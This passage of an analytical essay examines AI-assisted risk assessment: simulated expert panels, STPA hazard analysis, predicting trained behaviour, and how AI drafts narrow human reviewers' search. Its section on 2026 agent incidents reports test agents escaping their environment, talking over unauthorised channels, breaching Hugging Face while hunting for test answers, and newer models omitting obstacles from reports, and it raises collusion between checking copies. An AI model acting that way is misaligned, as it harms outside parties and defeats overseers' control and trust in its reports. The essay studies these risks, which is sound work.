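In all of these uses, people decided what counted as a failure before the search began. The aircraft researchers set a distance, the mathematicians supplied the conjectures, and the browser testers could rely on a long-standing agreement about what makes a flaw serious. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark only tests whether a system can solve problems, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is planning a new benchmark for what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

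Hazard identification includes a good deal of this harder work. A test engineer, or an LLM, has to think of laundry covering the vent before testing for it. Once the engineer has decided to measure the motor's temperature with a towel over the vent, the main hazard is already identified, and the search only fills in the details. Those details can matter a great deal, for instance if a thin shirt turns out to be more dangerous than a thick towel because it gets sucked into the vent.

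A company can reduce this limitation with a broader checker. It could record the machine's heat, noise, vibration, power use, radio signals and emissions, and flag any reading that differs from those of older models, rather than only testing against one temperature limit. That might expose a harm nobody had named, such as a gas given off by the plastic housing when warm. But a broader definition of failure makes the search more like novelty detection, with the same problem of many false alarms.

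A simulator contains only the mechanisms its makers wrote into it. If they didn't know that warm plastic gives off a gas, the simulated plastic won't give off any, and a broader checker won't help. Tests on a real machine can reveal effects its makers didn't expect, because the machine is subject to physical laws they may not have considered. But real tests are slower and reproduce only the conditions on the bench.

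An LLM and a search can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The LLM can suggest which people, objects and habits to include, drawing on far more experience than one engineering team has. The search can then test thousands of combinations and discard the harmless ones. LLMs are poor at ruling out harmless combinations when they only write about hazards. The pairing suits recombined hazards, provided the resulting harm is one that somebody already measures, such as heat.

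Testing would have done far less to reveal the harm from CFCs. If engineers in 1930 had run a refrigerator three million times on a perfect test bench, with sensors for poison, fire and explosion, every run would have indicated that the new coolant was safe. An ozone sensor would not have helped, because the damage happens in the stratosphere. To find the harm by experiment, somebody would first have had to ask where the gas goes after it leaks.

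## Can AI help to assess catastrophes that have never happened?

Assessors can't stage a catastrophic cyberattack to find out how likely one is, and if none has happened, they have no past cases to count. Their only evidence is then the fact that none has happened so far and whatever they know about how one could happen.

### A thousand clean trials

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies the earlier calculation about machine-years without an accident to separate trials.

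After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If people then use the system a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would cause nearly 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Eighty years without a particular kind of catastrophe rule out only annual rates above roughly 3.75%.

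These limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. A developer who asks a model 50 questions, 20 times each, gets 1,000 results. But if the model nearly always answers a given question the same way, those results provide closer to 50 trials' worth of evidence, and the limit rises to 6%.

Changed conditions are a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of the situations in real use are of a kind that never came up in testing, and the system fails in half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, above the supposed limit of 0.3%, even though it really did pass all 1,000 trials. This is another example of distribution shift, which can result from a new model, a new tool or a relaxed safeguard. AI developers often make such changes.

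### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

When assessors can't estimate a risk by counting past events, they build a scenario that runs from the hazard to the harm and estimate each step separately. Touzet and colleagues call this combination of scenario building and estimation "risk modelling". They also found that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries each supplement probabilities with fixed requirements for events they will not tolerate.

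The research organisation SaferAI has built models of this kind for cyberattacks that use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one, four factors give the expected damage per year:

attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

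As a hypothetical example, if 100 criminal groups each made 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeeded and each success did $100,000 of damage, the total damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. So several changes that look minor individually can combine to create a large risk.

Some of these attacks are common, and the researchers could use police, government and industry data for the baseline without AI. But there is no precedent for the same attacks by criminals with a far more capable AI system.

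An attacker has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is itself a product of probabilities. Multiplying these as if the steps were unrelated can badly understate the risk. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 11% if they are unrelated, but could be as high as 80% if a single skill decides all ten. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded and that the AI had a certain level of capability.

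Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and note that most current models assume that risk factors are independent. Modelling the links between factors soon becomes laborious, since five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. Workshop participants also worried that scenarios left out of a model count as zero risk, so many of these models may give only a lower bound on the total. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed those they considered unrealistic. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes unprecedented events harder to find.

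### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Quantitative risk models still need someone to supply the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that a direct conversion from an AI system's capabilities to risk would be desirable. No such conversion exists, so SaferAI's method, which the paper sets out, uses expert elicitation borrowed from the nuclear industry.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals of moderate skill hold a small company's data to ransom. They estimated each factor five times, each time imagining that the attackers had an AI system able to solve a harder security task and all the easier ones. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them.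 The experts then discussed one another's reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. A full set of answers for the ten factors was 50 estimates per person, and the process took weeks or months.

Because of that cost, the researchers also tried simulated experts. They wrote descriptions of five specialists with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. The simulated experts answered in a single round, because a second round had made little difference to the quality in early trials.

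The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. It did much worse on quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, which it estimated at up to 70% lower than the experts did. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied together, so if three factors are each 60% too low, their product is 6.4% of what it should be. For this scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

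Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts "conservative", meaning that they resembled the human experts who gave low estimates of risk. Safety engineers usually use the word for estimates that err on the high side, because overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it. A company that read "conservative" in the engineers' sense would wrongly conclude that the simulated experts tended to overestimate risk.

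The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did. Murray and colleagues suggest this could be genuine agreement or just a lack of variety among five roles played by one model.

Another fault can be seen without knowing the true risk. The exercise assumes that an AI system that can solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones, so it should be at least as useful to an attacker. Yet the simulated panel sometimes gave a lower risk for the harder task. The researchers suggest that they may have ranked the tasks wrongly, or that the model may have responded to how relevant a task was to the attack. They add that the human experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have prompted them to keep their answers in order.

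People made odd mistakes too. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparison with human estimates covers only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the main safeguard was a single specialist who checked the model's figures for implausible values. The specialist could easily miss the problem if each estimate was believable but all of them were somewhat low.

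### Do other models give the same answers?

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so this is not a fully independent check. Not all of the models' estimates were low. For the number of attackers and of attacks, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the human figures, while Opus 4.1's estimates of the help from very capable AI were higher than the human experts'.

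One gap came from the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The experts were supposed to adjust the $550,000, but most of the simulated ones started from $165,000 (0.3 × $550,000), the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. They found the misunderstanding by reading the models' written reasoning and could repeat the exercise straight away, which would have been difficult with a panel of busy specialists.

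They also tested the method on facts they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a guess based on the mean. But across the benchmarks, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had been shown. Assessing an unprecedented catastrophe always means working beyond the range of known cases, which is where these models were weakest.

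Agreement with human experts is also a limited standard. In an earlier study of malware that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by only 5 points.

Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can show a risk model is accurate without comparing its predictions with outcomes, but waiting for a catastrophe defeats the purpose of the assessment. They suggest partial checks, such as changing one input at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. They also note that two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same three safeguards in the same order. That ranking may be enough for a company deciding what to fix first, but not for a regulator who has to decide whether the total risk is tolerable.

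### A hazard analysis that needs no accidents

Estimating the steps in a scenario is useful only once somebody has thought of the scenario. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes finding scenarios for the most advanced AI systems with STPA, the method that examines how commands within a system could become unsafe. According to the paper, developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

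STPA suits unprecedented events because it does not require a failure rate or an earlier accident. The analyst lists the unsafe commands, then asks why each one might occur. The causes can be technical, such as a fault in a safeguard, or organisational, such as pressure to finish a project.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument and identified several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. He acknowledges that the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Google judged, with the benefit of hindsight, that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents that did occur.

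Mylius suggests that LLMs could do part of the work because STPA divides it into small tasks whose results people can trace. He did not test this. The experiments with brakes and infusion pumps give some support, but people already understand the dangers of those systems well.

### Predicting what a model will learn

Training data that look harmless can cause unintended behaviour. Researchers have found that a model can pick up a preference for a particular animal or politician from text that seems unrelated to it, even plain sequences of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes before training.

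Their method uses the model itself as the instrument. They run the untrained model (untrained on the new data, that is) over the new texts and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads. They average these into a single summary, h. Then they put test questions to the model and add a multiple of the summary to its activations, a:

ã = a + αh

If the altered model names pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, the researchers predict that training will have the same effect. The table shows the share of answers in which one model, Qwen3-14B, named the target.

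| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were good. The third got the direction right but missed most of the change, and the fourth got the direction wrong. Still, a keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in any of the four datasets. The predictions also took little computing time, about seven and a half minutes for the panda data, compared with 42 for training.

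Wang and colleagues obtained similarly mixed results for safety. Training on ordinary instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. Their method correctly predicted a rise, but to 52.1%.

The predictions depend on α, the strength of the adjustment. In one test on the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 17.6% at a strength of 2 but fell to zero at 3 because the model had begun to produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to what training later produced, an assessor could not choose that strength in advance.

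The method also requires someone to name the behaviour first. The researchers asked about favourite animals because they had built the data to promote pandas. A developer who didn't suspect a change in political preferences would have no reason to ask about Reagan.

### When a model assesses systems like itself

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one of its two benchmarks to define the current level of AI capability. The same model also played the experts, so it was in effect estimating how much harm criminals could do with a system about as capable as itself. Jackson and colleagues use the term "epistemic circularity" for cases like this, where the instrument comes from the same kind of technology as the thing it measures. They also warn that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in an assessment and give biased answers.

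That is a reason for caution, but it does not explain the low estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may underestimate rare damage without any motive to do so, simply because their training text contains little about it. If a model has never learned to recognise a danger, a copy of it will probably overlook that danger too, whether the copy is doing the work or checking it.

Developers face the problem more directly than SaferAI does, because they use their own models to test their products. In the arrangement Mylius analysed, a second copy of an AI agent helps to check the first one's work. He notes that the two copies might collude, so the arrangement also includes a less capable model and a human auditor.

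The company has an interest in a low estimate of risk, which lets it release a product sooner, and it chooses the questions, the settings and which results to publish. But a company's assessment of its own product can still be unfavorable. OpenAI found in its own evaluations that its newer models left known obstacles out of their reports.

Defenders of AI assessment reply that outside reviewers and a variety of models can reduce both problems. There is some evidence that a variety of models helps. In the ransomware exercise, Lorenz and Fritz found that different roles played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists had seen a summary of one another's arguments, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. Adding a second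 company's model therefore contributes much more variety than giving the first model a sixth expert role.

Different models can still lean the same way, as LLMs did when they rated security risks. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both estimated that the ice would add about 65 mm to sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 mm. The models may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence of that, because they probably learned from many of the same papers.

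An outside reviewer can question things that another model would not check, such as which harms the assessment covers and whether the company left out an unfavorable test result. The reviewer needs access to the company's records and the freedom to publish to do this. A reviewer who sees only the finished estimates can do little more than check the arithmetic.

### What the 2026 agent incidents reveal about foresight

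In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also entered other outside systems.

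The assumption that the test environment would contain the agents was wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the environment as secure. In a separate statement, OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally, and said the models were running under reduced safeguards. Earlier tests without an escape would have provided little evidence about this one if they had involved weaker models or stronger safeguards.

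An assessor also could not have counted the agents' runs as independent trials, because OpenAI found that its agents had been communicating with one another. When one agent's discovery can spread to others, a thousand runs without an incident may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and quoted OpenAI as saying that they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own report on the incident, said that the agent was mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things. On either account, an assessor who considered only malicious attackers would have missed the danger. SaferAI's nine scenarios all begin with a human attacker, which was reasonable for a study of misuse, but even perfect estimates for all nine would not have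 covered this event.

Mylius's analysis, published ten months earlier, had listed something close to it, though. One of its 18 hazards is an AI agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, for instance to outside services. OpenAI said that its agents communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to the internet. The analysis would still have missed two aspects of the incident. It covered agents already at work inside a company but left out the tests before deployment, and all six losses it considered fell on the AI company itself, not on a victim like Hugging Face. Mylius notes that a full analysis could include losses to other people.

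OpenAI also had its own warnings. Its report describes how agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and compromised a piece of shared software in early July, causing an outage. Axios reported that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. By the time of the breach, OpenAI's files already recorded the hazard of agents interfering with the systems around them, much as the English hospital's files recorded omitted doses.

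A system that only repeats known risks could have been useful here. Before each test, it could have compared the plan with the company's incident log and published hazard lists, and raised the question of what would happen if the agents got out. To find out whether a model would have identified the danger without those records, researchers could give the test plan to a model whose training ended before May 2026.

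A warning would also have had to reach someone who could stop the test. In one of the failures Mylius describes, a security team detects a problem but lacks the authority to shut the system down when research managers want to continue.

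## What happens when people review a risk assessment drafted by AI?

Companies that let AI draft risk assessments usually promise that a person will check the draft, as Meta does. This safeguard works only if reviewers still find the hazards they would have found without the draft. Suppose a draft for the phone-controlled dehumidifier lists a seized fan motor, a leaking tank and a worn cable. A reviewer might check all three carefully and never think about laundry covering the vent.

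### Four ways a draft can narrow the search

Siddique (2026) expresses this worry as a formula in *The Competence Shadow*. The "shadow" is the way an AI draft narrows an engineer's thinking, and Siddique gives four causes.

When AI drafts a risk assessment, reviewers find it harder to think of hazards that don't fit the draft's categories. For a robot that cares for elderly people, a draft about collisions and mechanical faults could distract engineers from how someone with dementia might react to the robot. Reviewers also tend to spend more time checking the draft than looking for missing hazards, because checking gives them visible progress and the search is open-ended. If they think of an unlisted hazard, they may doubt it because the AI left it out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

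Siddique represents each cause by the share of the reviewer's ability that remains after it. If the AI alone finds a share A of the hazards and the person alone finds H, then an AI draft followed by one reviewer finds:

A + (1 − A) × f × v × d × t × H

Here f is framing, v is the effort left after checking the draft, d is the share of unlisted hazards that the reviewer keeps despite doubts, and t is the time left after the schedule cut. The first term is the number of hazards in the draft, all of which the reviewer keeps, and the rest is the number the reviewer adds.

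In Siddique's example, the person alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. The table applies the four factors one after another.

| Factor | Value | Hazards found so far |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the reviewer searches as well as without a draft | | 94.8% |
| Framing | 0.8 | 88.8% |
| Effort spent checking the draft | 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Doubt about unlisted hazards | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| Shortened schedule | 0.6 | 68.0% |

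Together, the AI and the reviewer find 68% of the hazards, 17 percentage points less than the reviewer would have found alone. The reviewer's chance of noticing a hazard that the draft omits falls from 85% to under 9%.

Siddique estimates better results for two other arrangements. If people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges their lists, they find 88%. If a person finishes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90%.

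Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more optimistic about imperfect AI. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so together they find 94%. For a tired night-shift worker who finds 50% alone, adding the same AI would raise the share found to 85%. This calculation is the same as Siddique's formula with all four factors set to 1, so the two papers differ mainly on how much a draft changes the way people search. Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on people not deferring to the AI, and wants the AI to work as an extra check on them.

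### Do Siddique's numbers hold up?

Siddique did not measure the four factors in safety work and calls their values illustrative. Some of the paper's results also need correcting or qualifying.

The paper says that an AI draft does no harm if the AI alone finds at least 74% of the hazards. Its own formula gives a higher figure. If s is the product of the four factors, about 0.10, the break-even point is

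A = H(1 − s) / (1 − sH)

which comes to about 84% when H is 85%. The AI would therefore have to be almost as good as the person. An AI that found 75% would pass the paper's stated threshold, but the formula says that it and its reviewer would together find only 77%.

The 88% for separate work comes from three analysts, while the 85% baseline comes from one. For k analysts and an AI, the calculation is

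1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15ᵏ × 0.35

where 0.12 is the share of hazards that everyone misses because of common blind spots. One analyst and the AI would find 84%. Three analysts without the AI would find 88%, the same as with it. But the 85% baseline leaves out the blind spots. With them included, one analyst alone would find 77.5%, so the AI adds about 7 points to one person's work and almost nothing to the work of three.

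The comparison of who goes first is also uneven, because Siddique cuts the schedule by 40% only when the AI goes first. The next table shows the formulas' results with and without that cut.

| Arrangement | Schedule cut by 40% | Full schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 51% | 85% |
| AI first, then person | 68% | 70% |
| Person first, then AI | 67% | 90% |

Having the person go first raises the total by 20 points on a full schedule but hardly changes it on a shortened one. On the shortened schedule, either order does better than a person working alone. A company that uses AI to shorten assessments may therefore lose most of the benefit of having people go first.

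The formula also assumes that a reviewer with 30% of the usual effort left for searching finds 30% as many hazards. People probably notice obvious hazards early, so they might find more than 30%. But the AI has probably already listed many of the obvious ones, which leaves the reviewer to find the harder ones.

### Ten new hazards among a hundred

The formula treats all hazards alike, but the argument about AI and past assessments mainly concerns new hazards. Suppose a product has 90 recorded hazards and 10 unrecorded ones. The AI finds 70% of the recorded hazards and 20% of the unrecorded ones, while a person finds 90% and 40%. These figures are invented, but they give the same overall rates as Siddique's example, 65% for the AI and 85% for the person.

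| Arrangement | Recorded, out of 90 | Unrecorded, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, full schedule | 81 | 4.0 |
| Person alone, schedule cut | 49 | 2.4 |
| AI first, then person, schedule cut | 65 | 2.3 |
| Person first, then AI, schedule cut | 63 | 3.1 |
| Person first, then AI, full schedule | 84 | 4.6 |

A person reviewing an AI draft on a shortened schedule finds about 73% of the recorded hazards and 23% of the unrecorded ones. That is about a fifth fewer recorded hazards and more than two-fifths fewer unrecorded ones than a person finds working alone on a full schedule. The draft makes up for much of the lost time on recorded hazards, but on unrecorded ones the reviewer does no better than a person working alone on a shortened schedule.

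The order can affect how many new hazards are found even when the total barely changes. On the shortened schedule, going AI-first finds about 68 hazards and going person-first finds about 66. A company that looked only at the total would choose AI-first, which finds fewer new hazards.

This result assumes that the AI falls further behind people on unrecorded hazards than on recorded ones. If the AI found 31% of the unrecorded hazards, its rate would be about as close to the person's as it is on recorded hazards, and the loss of unrecorded hazards would be only about 15%. But reviewers may be especially quick to doubt a hazard that has no precedent, which would increase the loss.

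### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Overlooking problems matters more when a hazard list is incomplete, but most of the clearest evidence is about people following wrong recommendations.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters simulated the suggestions and deliberately made many of them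 wrong, so these figures do not show how often real systems mislead radiologists.

The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

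People are also less likely to correct a mistake when the correction takes more work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that found this among 2,784 people checking labels suggested by an AI. In a hazard table, adding a missing hazard usually takes more work than approving a listed one, because the reviewer has to write out the causes, effects and scores.

In the best-known field experiment on AI and professional judgment, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave GPT-4, which companies have long since replaced, to some of 758 management consultants (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first circulated in 2023). One task was a brand strategy case that required combining spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a critical clue. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the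 time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also got a short overview of prompt writing, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The two AI groups averaged about 19 points lower than the group without AI.

On a second task, developing and marketing a product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Newer models may well solve the brand strategy case, but the problem remains if users can't tell which tasks are beyond their model. A dehumidifier assessment could go wrong in the same way if the only sign of danger were a customer's remark about drying shirts.

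### What reviewers do with an incomplete draft

Code review is a closer test of missed hazards, because researchers can plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers started each review with no draft, with a GPT-4 draft, or with a draft that listed every planted flaw and that the researchers presented as AI output.

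The GPT-4 drafts listed 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no draft. Those with drafts reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The drafts missed some serious flaws, including a number converter that used base 8 where it should have used base 16.

These results allow a rough check of Siddique's formula. If GPT-4 and the developers had missed flaws independently, together they would have found about 71%. Siddique's factors, without the schedule cut, predict 47%. The actual figure was 50%, much closer to Siddique's prediction, though it also means that the draft did not make the developers worse at finding flaws.

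The GPT-4 draft seems to have narrowed the developers' search. They kept 89% of the problems in the draft and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Across all the reviews, developers without a draft commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those with one. The developers might also have found the same easy flaws as GPT-4, which would hold down the total even if the draft had no effect on how they searched. Reviews took 56 minutes on average with a draft and 42 without, although the difference could be due to chance. With only 24 reviews of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or loss.

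When the draft listed every planted flaw, the developers usually kept them all, so the quality of the result evidently depended heavily on what the draft contained.

### Cases in which AI help improved the work

AI can help people search more widely if it suggests where to look instead of giving them a finished list. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI help. One AI tool suggested messages that might provoke a failure, another judged the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the report. With all three, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of kinds of attack they tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3.

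When students had AI help, even the messages they wrote themselves worked more often, so they may have learned from the suggestions. Interviews with people who build AI applications suggest something similar. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows them possible harms. After reading that a filter might unfairly reject job applicants, one participant realised it could also damage the company's efforts to hire a more diverse workforce.

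The students were much less active when the AI gave them a conclusion. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports unchanged. The judging tool flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same type of failure in 264 of those. The researchers counted only 51 attempts as successful, so unless the two counts used different definitions of failure, the students accepted many false alarms.

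In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI or the person should go first by randomly assigning 70 doctors to see an AI's analysis of a case before or after writing their own. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

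This is consistent with Siddique's formula, because the AI was better than the doctors. It scored 87% or 90% on its own (the paper reports both figures), well above the formula's break-even point of about 73% for a person who scores 75%. A diagnosis score is not the same as a share of hazards found, but the comparison suggests that AI drafts may be safe for tasks on which the AI clearly outperforms the people who check it. The doctors' scores also suggest that reviewers can make the result worse than the AI's own by rejecting some of its correct answers, which the formula does not account for.

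There is little evidence from safety engineering itself. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reports that its AI-driven process found 20% more hazards than safety engineers working by hand, in up to 80% less time. But the tool's developers ran the comparison, and a longer list may contain more invalid entries. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a plan to test whether LLMs help practitioners check security threats, but reports only a pilot with 41 students. Siddique calls for experiments in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published.

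### Who should go first, and who should do what?

For a new kind of product, the evidence favours having a person look for hazards before reading the AI's draft. The experiment with doctors suggests that this order does little harm even when the AI is strong, and it helps people find new hazards when the AI is weak. Tufano and colleagues also recommend using AI reviews only after a manual one. A company that cannot afford two full analyses could give each reviewer 20 minutes to list hazards before opening the draft. This would be much cheaper and might capture many of the ideas that reviewers would miss if they read the draft first.

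The software may need to hide the AI's draft until reviewers have saved their own list of risks. Developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to get the AI's review at the start, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

An AI that answers after a person can also be influenced by that person's answer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but saw signs that it followed the answer anyway. A company could have the AI write its list without seeing the person's, then use a separate session to compare the two.

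An AI draft could be a reasonable starting point for routine changes if the company has shown that the AI finds recorded hazards about as well as its reviewers do. The company would still have to decide which changes are routine, and a new product can look ordinary because its hazard is a new combination of familiar ones.

AI can also search old complaints for similar accidents. LLMs are weaker at estimating likelihood and severity, so people should make their own estimates before they see the AI's. An AI could suggest unusual users and situations for the team to think through, as the suggestion tool did for the students, rather than give the team conclusions to approve.

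Siddique also considers an arrangement in which the AI only formats documents, checks references to standards and fills in templates. Quality stays at about 84%, close to the person's 85%, while this supporting work takes 30% less time. Keeping the AI to these tasks is difficult because an instruction such as "complete the FMEA table" sounds like paperwork but could let the AI choose the failure modes.

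If the AI does write part of the analysis, it can at least prompt the reviewer for additions. Tetteh and colleagues instructed the model in their STPA tool to prompt the engineer for additions and removals after each major part, and to list areas where it may have missed hazards. A specific question, such as what might be lying on top of the machine, is probably more useful than a general request to check the list. But if the AI chooses every question, the questions may have the same gaps as the draft.

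### Recording where each hazard came from

A finished hazard table may not reveal whether engineers searched for hazards independently or merely approved an AI draft. Siddique therefore recommends that outside assessors ask whether the engineers or the AI went first, what evidence there is that the AI is good enough, and where each hazard came from.

The system that Park and colleagues built stores both the AI's draft and the report that the person submitted, so they could count the reports submitted without edits. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that bases its scenarios on reports in NASA's aviation safety database and gives analysts evidence to use when reviewing them. Links to sources help reviewers check recorded hazards, but requiring a link for every entry would exclude hazards that haven't been recorded.

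For each hazard, a useful record would include who or what first proposed it, whether any person who proposed it had already seen the AI's list, what evidence supports it, and who changed or rejected it and why. For the dehumidifier, an entry might record that a test engineer thought of laundry on the vent before opening the draft, which omitted it, and that a bench test confirmed the overheating. Such entries would show how much the reviewers add to the AI's work and how often they reject hazards that later prove real.

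A company could also measure directly how much a draft narrows reviewers' search. It could remove a few confirmed hazards from some drafts, count how many the reviewers put back, and restore the rest before anyone decides about the product. If reviewers find 80 of 100 such hazards without a draft but put back only 20 of 100 when working from one, the draft has cut their chance of finding an omitted hazard by three-quarters. Reviewers may do even worse on new hazards, since the test uses only known ones.
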